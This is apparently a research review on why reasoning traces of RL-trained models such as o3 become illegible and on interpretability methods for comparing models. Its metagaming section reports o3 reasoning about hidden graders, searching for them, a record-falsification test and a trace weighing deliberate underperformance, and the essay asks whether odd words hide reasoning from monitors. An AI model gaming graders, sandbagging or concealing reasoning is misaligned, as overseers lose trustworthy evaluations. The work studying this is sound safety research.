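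Much of the gibberish that Jose found in DeepSeek-R1 therefore probably came from the hosting. But this doesn't show how a model writes without help, because DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on readable examples before reinforcement learning. That fine-tuning could be an example of the countermeasures that Schoen thinks are necessary.

### Why are Claude's traces so readable?

The two sides also disagree about how to interpret Anthropic's Claude models. According to *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, Anthropic stopped putting deliberate pressure on its models' reasoning traces with the 4.5 series, but fine-tuned the newer models on data from the older ones.

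To nostalgebraist, this suggests that a good starting point is enough, since the newer models kept writing readable traces after the direct pressure ended. Schoen objects that this pressure helped create the starting point, so no Claude model shows what happens without it. Both could be right, since readable starting traces may be enough to keep a model's language clear, even if direct training helped to produce those traces in Claude's case.

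Anthropic also continued to expose some reasoning traces to the reward by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the company's disclosures. A technical error gave the reward function access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents as its most capable model at the time. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

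Exposure of this kind doesn't mean the reward favoured clear writing, and Anthropic is unsure how large its effect on the traces was, according to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Ryan Greenblatt guesses in Redwood Research's post that the accidents weren't the main influence. Claude doesn't separate its reasoning sharply from its replies and sometimes reasons in the reply itself, so training that improves the replies probably changes the traces too. Greenblatt also thinks Claude writes down less of its reasoning than OpenAI's models do, in which case its traces could be easier to read but less useful to a monitor.

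nostalgebraist complains that Schoen's position is hard to test if every illegible trace counts in its favour and every legible one can be put down to undisclosed training. The complaint is fair, but the opposite view has a similar weakness, because supporters can blame any illegible model on a poor starting point. Developers rarely publish enough about their training to rule out either explanation. Google and xAI, for example, have not said enough for outsiders to know whether the readable traces of Gemini and Grok needed special training.

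DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the closest public test, since it was trained with neither example traces nor a language reward. Its poor readability is what Schoen would expect, yet nostalgebraist remembers its traces as much more legible than o3's. A better experiment would first train several copies of one base model on different sets of traces, then give them all the same reward for correct answers and track how their use of particular words changes. If meanings shifted by similar amounts in every copy, that would support Schoen's view, while large differences between the copies would point to the starting traces as the cause.

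## Do the strange words mean anything to the model?

Strange words in a trace may carry information that the model uses, or they may be remnants of training that carry none. Jose surveyed the legibility of 14 models in 2025 and considered three explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the words are meaningless. On this view, unstable training has left the model prone to producing improbable tokens, which have no effect on its answers.

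In *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), Caleb Biddulph offers another explanation, comparing reinforcement learning to evolution, which can leave an animal with an organ it no longer needs. Training reinforces text that accompanied correct answers, whether or not the text caused them, so a trace may keep passages whose content doesn't contribute to the answer. Jose adds that such passages could still help just by being there, because the network runs another round of computation for each token and a familiar word may prompt the next step.

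The remaining possibility is that the strange words are a code. The model may have learned to compress information into a few words, or to reason with ideas that ordinary language expresses badly. A reader who didn't know the code would then miss steps in the reasoning.

These explanations make different predictions about what researchers should find:

| Explanation | If they delete the strange words | If they put arbitrary words in their place and retrain | If they compare strange and clear traces |
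|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | No loss of accuracy | No loss | Strange traces are no better |
| Vestigial reasoning | Possibly some loss | Little or no loss | Strange traces are no better |
| Code | Loss | Loss | Strange traces may be more accurate, or shorter |

The replacement words have to be arbitrary because replacing every "vantage" with "lantern" would only rename an item in the code. Different words may also have different explanations, even in the same trace.

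Biddulph's main evidence for vestigial reasoning comes from a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues trained to approve or reject loan applications. The reward depended on a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The trained model followed the rule 99.5% of the time, often after writing reasoning that didn't mention it. When Arditi forced the model to answer without reasoning, it still followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning.

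Biddulph concludes that the model could mostly do without its trace, and attributes the lower accuracy to the unfamiliar format. But if the rule approves half of the applicants, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model lost between 37% and 52% of its advantage over chance. The trace may have provided some of that lost advantage. The traces were also in plain English, so the experiment shows how useless text might survive training but not why it would become strange. Biddulph accepts that a length penalty would probably remove such text.

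### Cutting off the illegible part

Jose tested whether illegible text matters by removing it from traces written by QwQ, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. Jose graded each trace for illegibility in chunks and cut it where the score reached 6. A second copy of QwQ received the text before the cut, with the reasoning marked as finished, and had to answer immediately. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%.

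The cut removed everything after that point, including any sensible steps, so this result doesn't by itself show that the model needs its illegible text. One critic described a model adding 43, 29, 86 and 12. It writes that 43 + 29 is 72, then "marinade marinade", then that 72 + 86 is 158, then more "marinade", and finally that 158 + 12 is 170. If researchers cut the trace at the first "marinade", the model has to answer with two numbers still to add. It will probably make more mistakes, even though "marinade" contributed nothing.

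Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters instead of 5,000 and got similar results. The smaller chunks located the start of the illegible text more precisely, but the test still discarded all the later text. The model also lost the computation that comes with writing more tokens, and had to answer at a point where it normally wouldn't. When Jose let QwQ continue reasoning after the cut, it often wrote at least as much again. Cutting legible traces at the same points would show how much of the 36% comes from stopping early.

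In another test, Jose sampled 100 traces from QwQ for each question and measured the correlation between legibility and correct answers. The average was 0.061, so legibility accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in correctness. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, but chance would produce some of this variation. With 100 samples and no real relationship, the correlation for a single question would typically be about 0.1 away from zero.

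If QwQ had a code that worked better than ordinary language, its illegible traces should have been more accurate. Jose therefore considers a code unlikely and favours vestigial reasoning as the explanation. The result is weaker evidence against a code that works about as well as ordinary language. A code could also help QwQ without making its illegible traces more accurate than the others, if QwQ becomes illegible mainly when it is already having trouble with a problem. Reflection can look harmful for a similar reason, because models reconsider after an attempt has gone wrong.

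The hosting problem that affected Jose's DeepSeek-R1 results may also affect both tests. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* compares two hosts' answers to the questions on which the original host's traces were least legible. The answers were wrong 78% of the time with the original host and 48% of the time with the new host, whose traces were clear. Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the DeepSeek-R1 results and that the paper didn't support some of its conclusions. Jose thinks the QwQ results are less sensitive to the host, but isn't confident. If a host's settings inserted random tokens into QwQ's traces, the tests would mostly measure how well the model performs despite those tokens.

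Jose also pointed out that illegible reasoning could be worse than clear reasoning but still better than stopping. nostalgebraist agreed, having meant only that the gibberish didn't help compared with clear reasoning. The comparison between hosts doesn't show whether DeepSeek-R1 would have done even worse without the gibberish.

### How much nonsense can a trace contain?

The critic with the "marinade" example proposed a better experiment. A language model would delete only the nonsensical words from a set of traces, and researchers would fine-tune the reasoning model on the edited traces so that it got used to them. The critic was 90% confident that performance would drop by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for traces as strange as o3's, partly because even capable models have trouble telling which words matter. Jose had considered a similar experiment but didn't run it. In earlier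 work, training a model on paraphrased reasoning had lowered performance by about 3–4%, so a drop of that size wouldn't show that the deleted words had special meanings.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment on small models trained from scratch. The models learned to solve artificial school mathematics problems, such as working out how many organs the animals in a salt marsh have in total. A program could determine which quantities each solution needed and check every step of a trace.

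In one version, the researchers paired each training problem with the trace of an unrelated problem. The resulting models never wrote a valid trace but answered 82% of problems correctly at the difficulty levels used in training. They solved nearly all problems that needed up to four operations but only about 20% of those that needed fifteen. Always answering zero would have been right about 15% of the time, whereas a model trained on valid traces solved 98.8% of the fifteen-operation problems. Evidently, the small models could solve short problems without a useful trace but needed one for long problems.

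Scrambling about a tenth of the text in the training traces did no harm. On problems with 23 operations, harder than any in training, the model trained on scrambled traces scored 60.1% and the model trained on clean ones scored 58.0%. Scrambling 30% of the text lowered the score to 27.8%. A model can therefore learn to work around some nonsense if enough sensible text remains, so a correct answer after a partly garbled trace doesn't show that the garbled part meant anything. However, these models learned by imitating text that the researchers had scrambled, and a model that developed its own odd words under reward might use them differently.

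Traces can also contain a lot of material that the answer doesn't depend on. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a study in which removing half of the reasoning barely affected performance. Researchers therefore shouldn't expect every word in a trace to have a function, though this result is only weak evidence about odd words in particular.

### Words that help without meaning anything

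Filler-token experiments show that the mere presence of extra words can sometimes improve a model's answers. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 leading models that had to answer without writing a trace. The researchers inserted a sequence, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, before the answer. The sequence was the same for every question, so it couldn't contain information about any particular problem.

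With ten solved examples in the prompt, the counting sequence raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8% to 81.8%, and on arithmetic with several nested steps from 45.8% to 57.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but did not improve on the nested arithmetic. GLM-5 showed no significant improvement on either task.

The choice of filler also mattered, in ways unrelated to its meaning. The researchers tried 17 kinds on Qwen3-235B. Some, including random numbers and the digits of pi, were among the most harmful when the prompt contained no examples but helped when it contained ten. When the task was counting the variables in a piece of code, a list of animals helped much more than the Fibonacci numbers. When the researchers copied the activations for the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, in roughly the first third of the network's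 layers, they recovered more than 90% of the difference.

A word can thus reliably affect a model's computation without representing anything in the problem. The mechanism is still unclear. On multiplication problems given without examples, filler tokens still helped when the researchers blocked their access to the question, so the model couldn't have been using those tokens to work on that particular problem.

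Reinforcement learning can also make a model prefer certain filler words. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with examples of many kinds of filler and let it produce its own. On multiplication, it settled on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet (such as "alpha" and "bravo") after about 30 steps, although writing filler improved pass@8 by only about 1% compared with writing none. Someone who saw only the finished model might reasonably suspect that the fruits it listed before every multiplication were a code. Something similar could explain how "marinade" became common in o3's traces. However, Baherwani and colleagues credited the reward only to the answer tokens, so the preferences in their experiment developed indirectly.

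Another of their experiments shows why a drop in accuracy after deleting text is hard to interpret. They trained the model to solve two school mathematics problems in one response and penalised any work on the second problem in the first trace. The model was 96.5% accurate on the second problem. Deleting the first trace lowered accuracy to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored it. The model relied on having something in that position, regardless of its content.

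### What a learned code looks like

Models can learn a real code if researchers train them to use one. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, added 64 initially meaningless tokens to a model's vocabulary. The model read a worked solution and wrote a short sequence of the new tokens. The researchers then hid the solution while the model learned to produce the answer, so information from the solution could reach the answer only through the new tokens. Afterwards, the model practised writing the tokens from the question alone and went through reinforcement learning.

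Qwen3-8B trained in this way scored 90.8% on 500 MATH problems with an average of 144 tokens per response. A version that reasoned in ordinary language scored 92.6% but used 1,671 tokens. In a separate test, shuffling the new tokens lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, so their order seems to carry information. Some of that drop could be because the model wasn't used to shuffled sequences.

Reinforcement learning didn't produce a useful code without the earlier stages. A model that skipped them and used the new tokens in reinforcement learning scored 82.0%, about the same as the 82.4% it had scored before any of this training. However, the new tokens had no meaning at first, and it might be easier for training to extend the meanings of existing words such as "vantage" and "watchers" than to create meanings from nothing.

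o3's repetitive passages don't look much like this code, which is short and sensitive to order. In one test, nostalgebraist gave o3 a string of eight of its own odd words, including "marinade", "vantage" and "disclaim", and told it to keep thinking until it understood them. o3 tried counting letters and replacing the words with synonyms, but found no hidden message. It then fell into a loop and wrote the same 14-word string 14 times before it broke off and tried shifting the alphabet. Repeating a string gives the model more rounds of computation but adds almost no information, so a compressed code would have no use for it.

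Schoen doubts that such tests show much about how the words work inside a trace, because a model might use a word in its own reasoning without being able to explain it when it appears in a question. People can likewise follow grammatical rules they can't state. Still, the test makes it less likely that the words have meanings o3 can put into English.

### "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator"

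The best evidence that words acquired new meanings comes from o3's vocabulary for graders and overseers. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI borrow the term "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what to do in it. For example, a player might guess that a door is safe because the person running the game wouldn't kill everyone in the first hour. In a language model, metagaming means reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario it has been given.

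The shift in o3's vocabulary during its capability training fits this description. Across five tests of behaviour, Schoen and Nitishinskaya classified each use of "watchers", "scoreboard", "aggregator" and "reward" as referring to something inside or outside the scenario. All four words came to refer more often to something outside it.

Metagaming also rose steadily in the record-falsification test, where the traces stayed about the same length. The test puts the model in charge of a treatment plant whose readings exceed a limit and gives it a reason to falsify the log. In a late version of o3, 54.9% of the traces contained metagaming.

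The reasoning also depended on the consequences of the model's score. In another test, OpenAI told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its deployment, and the model increasingly reasoned about being evaluated during training. This reasoning did not increase when OpenAI reversed the rule, so that scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment. A verbal habit with no function would probably have spread in both versions. During the same training, o3 also searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed was there, so the idea of being evaluated seems to have affected its actions as well as its writing.

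Some of o3's categories were broader than the ones people normally use. In one trace it used "reward", "grade" and "score" interchangeably, and in another it referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" when guessing how its answer would be scored. GPT-5 similarly used "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. It even used the name in connection with mine safety, apparently while thinking of similar tasks that it may have made up.

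In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), a critic of OpenAI's way of classifying the words asks what the "narrative of the scenario" could be for a model that only receives text and has to infer where it came from. The problem is obvious when a test tells the model it is being evaluated, because the evaluators are then part of the narrative. Schoen replied that the concept is loose and needs improvement, but that some cases are clear, such as when a model doing an ordinary task decides not to cheat because a monitor that was never mentioned might notice. The overall trend probably holds despite this objection, although the exact share of "outside" uses depends on where one draws the line.

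A more basic difficulty is that a word can refer to something new without changing its meaning. "The president" refers to a different person after an election but still means the same thing. "Watchers" may be another example. "Scoreboard" and "aggregator" are better evidence of a change in meaning, because they don't normally mean a hidden grading process. The change also seems more systematic than the confusion between a dog and its grooming that Sullivan and Koller found in a small Llama model.

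### "Disclaim" and "illusions"

Unlike the new uses of "watchers", words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadow" stand out in a simple word count. They often appear in the repetitive passages that became much more common after o3's safety training, so they and the new uses of "watchers" may have different origins.

In an informal test, someone asked o3 to create a sudoku puzzle and added "disclaim marinade disclaim illusions" to the request. The summary of o3's reasoning didn't mention the extra words. When the tester replaced them with "glitch quantum glitch syntax", o3 remarked on the phrase and treated it as a matter of style. The tester suggested that o3's odd words work like padding, pushing its activations in some simple direction without conveying meaning.

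The result may not be reliable. When someone else tried the "glitch" prompt, o3's only related comment was about aiming for a "glitchy feel", which is an easier theme to apply to a puzzle than "disclaim". Near-synonyms such as "renounce sauce renounce visions" produced one brief, inaccurate comment about renouncing references. Both people could see only summaries of o3's reasoning, and neither reported enough repetitions to rule out chance.

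The words also follow some grammatical patterns. o3 used "overshadows" for one instruction taking priority over another, and according to Schoen, a reader can often roughly tell what "disclaim illusions of" means. "Marinade" seems to have less meaning, since 100 of its 114 appearances in one set of traces were in the same phrase, "they parted disclaim marinade". A word that rarely appears outside one phrase adds little meaning of its own, like "kith" in "kith and kin".

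The same words can appear in an otherwise intelligible argument, as in an o3 trace that Schoen quotes in a discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. o3 considers whether a test could distinguish a cunning model that fails on purpose from an incompetent one. It concludes that a test couldn't, then writes "But overshadow parted illusions:" and points out that ChatGPT normally scores well, so a low score would look deliberate. A person might write "But there's a catch" in the same place. The phrase may help o3 to change direction, or "But" may be enough on its own. Deleting the other three words and resampling the rest of the trace many times would help to tell which.

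Schoen thinks that the long repetitions probably have no function but that other uses of the same words do, which seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. A single verdict on o3's "language" would therefore be misleading, because "watchers" often refers to something identifiable, while a long run of "illusions" almost certainly refers to nothing.

### A new name or a new concept?

Even if "scoreboard" has acquired a new meaning, the model may have had the concept before reinforcement learning. Pretraining data includes text about exams, hidden software tests, school inspectors and employees who behave differently when the manager is watching. A base model could learn from such text an idea like "whoever decides whether this counts as a success". Reinforcement learning could then attach a new name to that idea and make the model use it more often. "Redwood" may have widened in meaning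 as "hoover" did in Britain, where it came to mean any vacuum cleaner without anyone needing a new concept of vacuum cleaners.

A more interesting possibility is that the base model represented graders, monitors and hidden tests separately, and training led o3 to represent them as a single thing that affects its decisions. o3 would then have a concept that the base model lacked, though one made of familiar parts. o3 uses "reward", "grade" and "score" interchangeably, which fits this idea, but people also use such words loosely without merging the concepts.

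OpenAI reports one internal measurement, and it is inconclusive. OpenAI steered o3 along a direction meant to distinguish evaluation from deployment. The results varied between tests, and sometimes steering either way removed the model's misaligned actions. OpenAI takes this as support for its view that the model doesn't use the human distinction between evaluation and deployment. But if steering either way has the same effect, it may just have disturbed the model, and a poorly chosen direction could give mixed results whatever concepts the model has.

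Researchers could measure this better by recording o3's activations wherever "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" refers to a hidden grader, and looking for a direction that the three words share but that is absent when "scoreboard" refers to a football match. They would then run the base model on the same traces and on human writing about examiners and inspectors. A matching direction in the base model would suggest that training had only given an existing concept a new name or use. If the base model had several separate directions where o3 had one, and removing o3's direction made o3 stop searching for graders, that would be good evidence that training had combined old concepts into a new one. The strongest evidence of a new concept would be a direction in o3 that had the same effect on behaviour but matched no direction, or combination of directions, in the base model.

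The useful test for "disclaim" and "illusions" is to replace the activations at those words with activations recorded at the same words in a trace about a different problem. The swap should change o3's later steps or its answer if the words carry information about the problem, and make little difference if they are only padding. Outsiders can't run either test, because OpenAI hasn't released o3's parameters and, according to Schoen, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b doesn't use this vocabulary.

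## Do models trained this way have internal features that their base models lacked?

Unlike o3, many smaller reasoning models are open-weight, so researchers have been able to compare the activations of several with those of their base models. Some studies find that training reused directions the base model already had, while others report features that training seems to have created. The tools used in both kinds of study can give misleading results.

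### Steering and sparse autoencoders

To steer a model, researchers need a direction. They often get one by subtracting averages. They record the activations at places where a behaviour is about to occur, average them, and subtract the average over all the places they recorded:

$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{behaviour}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{all}})$$

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the average activation just before backtracking is (3, 1) and the overall average is (1, 1), then v is the difference, (2, 0). The researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of v at one layer while it writes. Adding 2v, for example, turns an activation of (1, 4) into (5, 4). If the model then backtracks more often, adding v is enough to cause backtracking. That doesn't show that the model relies on v when it backtracks without steering, or that training built the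 behaviour on v.

Subtracting averages works only if researchers know which behaviour to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being told. It is a small network that learns to copy a model's activations in two stages. Its encoder turns each activation h into a long list of feature activations f, almost all of them zero. Its decoder gives each feature a vector d, multiplies it by that feature's activation and adds up the results:

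$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_j f_j \, d_j$$

where b is a constant vector. Training makes the copy ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping few features active. Suppose b is zero and three features have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could copy the activation (3, 4) with 3 of the first feature and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third alone. The preference for few active features favours the third. Researchers then read the passages where that feature is most active to work out what it responds to.

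An autoencoder trained on one model's activations can describe another model only in terms of the features it learned from the first.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a version of the autoencoder that can handle two models at once. Both models read the same text. The crosscoder combines their activations into a single list of feature activations, then uses one set of decoder vectors to copy the base model's activations and another set to copy the trained model's. Each feature therefore has two vectors, and their lengths show how much it contributes to each model:

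$$s_j = \frac{\|d_j^{\text{trained}}\|}{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{trained}}\|}$$

This is the relative-norm score. A feature whose vector is (3, 4) in both models has a length of 5 in each and a score of 0.5, so the models share it. A feature whose vector is (0, 0.5) in the base model and (0, 4.5) in the trained model scores 0.9, which makes it nearly specific to the trained model. A score of 1 means the base model's vector has a length of zero.

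It is tempting to read a score of 1 as proof that the base model lacks the feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed why it isn't. The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse with a penalty on each feature's activation multiplied by the combined length of its two vectors. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the trained model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.6 per unit of length. If the feature's activation is 1, the crosscoder chooses the length n that minimises

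$$(c - n)^2 + 0.6\,n$$

for each model, where c is the concept's strength there. The minimum is at n = c − 0.3. The trained model's vector gets a length of 0.7 and the base model's gets zero, for a score of 1, although the base model had the concept at nearly a third of the strength.

The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model, because the penalty is no higher when it does. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, but measuring how well they explained the base model's activations showed that many were present there too. A variant called BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features and doesn't penalise vector length, largely avoided both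 errors.

Crosscoders can also err in the opposite direction. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains that the original penalty favours features exclusive to one model. But Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, argue that reconstructing two models' activations at once favours shared features, since each of these helps with both models. In artificial data with known features, their crosscoders learned the exclusive features later than the shared ones. They then reserved part of the feature list for each model, which recovered more of the truly exclusive features but usually produced more false exclusive features too.

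### A backtracking direction from the base model

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of reuse. It studies Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's output. GPT-4o marked where the reasoning model backtracked in 300 of its traces. The researchers ran both models on these traces and computed a direction for each model from its activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

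Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model induced backtracking about as well as adding the reasoning model's own direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction didn't directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so it seems to represent something more abstract that leads the reasoning model to reconsider.

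We would expect this pattern if training had put an old representation to a new use. However, the direction is only part of the mechanism, because it was active in much of the reasoning model's ordinary text, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, though the direction had a much larger effect. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking under steering by counting "wait" and "hmm", so they could have missed backtracking that the base model expressed in other words.

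A bigger problem is that the reasoning model learned by imitation, and outcome-based reinforcement learning may change a model differently.

### Steering base models at the right moments

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training directly, using nine pairs of base and reasoning models. Four of the reasoning models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, were trained with reinforcement learning alone. Four were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and QwQ-32B was trained on example traces and then with reinforcement learning.

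For each reasoning model, the researchers trained a very small sparse autoencoder on activations averaged over whole sentences, which sorted the model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories. They then learned a steering vector for each category in the base model, adjusting it to make the base model's next token more like the reasoning model's.

The final step was to build a hybrid. The base model writes the answer, and nothing happens while the two models agree on the next token. When they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the matching vector steers the base model. A small additional network sets the strength of the steering. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovered:

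$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

On 500 MATH problems, for instance, Qwen2.5-32B scored 61.1%, its Open-Reasoner-Zero version 95.8% and the hybrid 81.8%. The hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap between the other two models (20.7 of 34.7 points). The table gives the results for seven of the nine pairs.

| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | GSM8K | 500 MATH problems | 1,000 other MATH problems |
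|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning (QwQ) | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

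Average recovery was about 76% for the models trained only by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for the others, which matches its results only if QwQ is included. The four models trained only by imitation average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, whereas imitation changes the steps themselves.

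The Llama pair is the one Ward and colleagues studied. Steering its base model recovered essentially nothing, which agrees with their failure to make that model backtrack. The two studies suggest that training by imitation gave directions already in the base model a new role, while training by reward made the model use existing abilities at better times. This difference also weakens the case for applying Ward and colleagues' result to DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

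The hybrid's performance depended on both the choice of category and the vectors. For the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, average recovery on GSM8K and the 500 MATH problems was about 77%. Recovery fell to 20–28% when the researchers chose the category at random, and below zero when they replaced the vectors with random directions. In the hybrids based on reinforcement learning, steering affected only about 5–12% of tokens, so the vectors did not determine the solutions word by word.

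But the hybrids did worse than average in the cases that matter most, recovering only about half to three-fifths of the gain on MATH for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. The smallest model recovered nearly all of its gain on the 500 MATH problems, but that gain was only 9.3 percentage points. The unrecovered part could come from new features, or from base-model features that a handful of vectors can't control precisely enough.

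Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's choices, so a vector might add something to the base model instead of activating something already there. This is less likely to explain the whole effect because the number of vectors was limited and the same procedure achieved little for the models trained by imitation. However, they acknowledge that those weak results could reflect the limits of their method for finding vectors.

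A more serious gap is that the experiment doesn't show how the reasoning model, which determines when to steer and which vector to use, represents those choices. If training had given it a new concept of a step that is likely to be wrong, the hybrid would use that concept whenever it read the reasoning model's activations. The result would still look as if the base model had lacked only the right timing for checks. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that the reasoning model uses a new concept to determine when to steer.

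### How many new features does reward add?

Researchers can use a crosscoder to look directly for features that a base model lacked. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one version with GRPO, rewarding correct answers, and the other to imitate correct traces from a larger Qwen model.

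Most features scored close to 0.5 in both comparisons with the base model. Imitation produced many features that scored above 0.8, including some close to 1, while reinforcement learning produced very few. A crosscoder that covered all three models showed the same pattern, as did repeating the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

This supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly preserves the base model's representations, but Shi and colleagues used a learning rate fifty times higher for imitation (0.00005) than for reinforcement learning (0.000001). The learning rate scales the size of each update, so this difference could explain some of the larger change under imitation.

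The text they gave the crosscoder may also have favoured finding features learned by imitation. Half was general web text and half was reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1. Those traces are more like the material the imitating model learned from than what a model develops for itself under reward. The crosscoder would have had little chance to find a feature that activates only in the reinforcement-trained model's own traces. It also used the kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, so some of the features it assigned to imitation may have existed in the base model.

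Shi and colleagues then asked which features account for the model's improvement outside mathematics. From each of five sets of general questions, they selected those that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right. They looked for features that were more active in the trained model at the last token, and kept those that stood out on all five sets. This left 50 features in the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in the 7-billion-parameter one.

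Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail 14–46% of the selected items, and setting them to a high value made the base models solve 12.5–56%. Both effects also appeared on two other sets of questions that the researchers hadn't used to choose the features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model has the necessary knowledge but doesn't normally activate it.

The selection of test items weakens this conclusion. The base model got every selected item wrong and the trained model got every one right, so a disturbance can only help the base model and only hurt the trained one. OpenBookQA questions have four options, so a base model reduced to guessing would get 25% of the selected items right. The reported gains there were 36.3% for the smaller model and 12.5% for the larger. Amplifying an equal number of randomly chosen features, and testing items that the base model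 already answered correctly, would show how much of the effect is specific to these features.

The researchers chose the features by their effects, not by what activates them, so even if the effect is specific, it remains unclear what concept any of them represents. But an effect in the base model would suggest that reward had strengthened something already there rather than created it.

### Thirteen features "from scratch"

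*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the most direct claim that reward forms new features. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems with GRPO and examined 29 checkpoints. They identified 13 features whose scores started near zero and rose steadily, and concluded that reinforcement learning had built them from scratch. The paper describes four:

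- One responds to the set phrase that introduces a final answer.
- One responds to the openings of structured solution steps, such as "Identify the condition" or "Determine the angles".
- One responds to "we can write" before a new equation.
- One responds to words that introduce an action, including "test", "using" and "start".

These are recognisable habits of mathematical writing, and it is plausible that training made them more common. Whether the base model lacked the features is a different matter, because the rising score doesn't measure how active a feature is. It is called ReasonScore, and for each feature i it is

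$$\frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}} \, H_i^{\alpha} - \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}}$$

Here μ⁺ is the feature's average activation on a chosen list of reasoning words, and μ⁻ is its average on all other words. Dividing by the totals gives the feature's share of all activation. H, which is between 0 and 1, lowers the score of a feature that responds to only a few groups of reasoning words, and α sets by how much.

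Suppose H is 1 and a feature accounts for 0.02% of the activation on reasoning words and 0.02% on other words. Its score is zero, although it is active on both. If those shares later become 0.03% and 0.01%, the score rises to 0.02%, which could happen without an increase in the feature's overall activity. A score near zero therefore doesn't mean that a feature was absent.

The autoencoder may also miss features in the early model, because the researchers trained it only on activations from the last checkpoint, at step 58, and then applied it unchanged to the earlier ones. Its features are thus those that best describe the finished model. If the early model represented the same thing in a slightly different direction, the autoencoder would detect it weakly or not at all. An autoencoder trained on both ends of the run, or a crosscoder, would allow a fairer comparison.

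The early model may also have rarely written phrases such as "we can write", so a feature for them could have been present but inactive. Running the base model on traces from the end of training would test this. Steering with the 13 features would show whether behaviour depends on them. Without evidence that it does, these features don't meet the definition of an internal concept, whether or not the base model had them.

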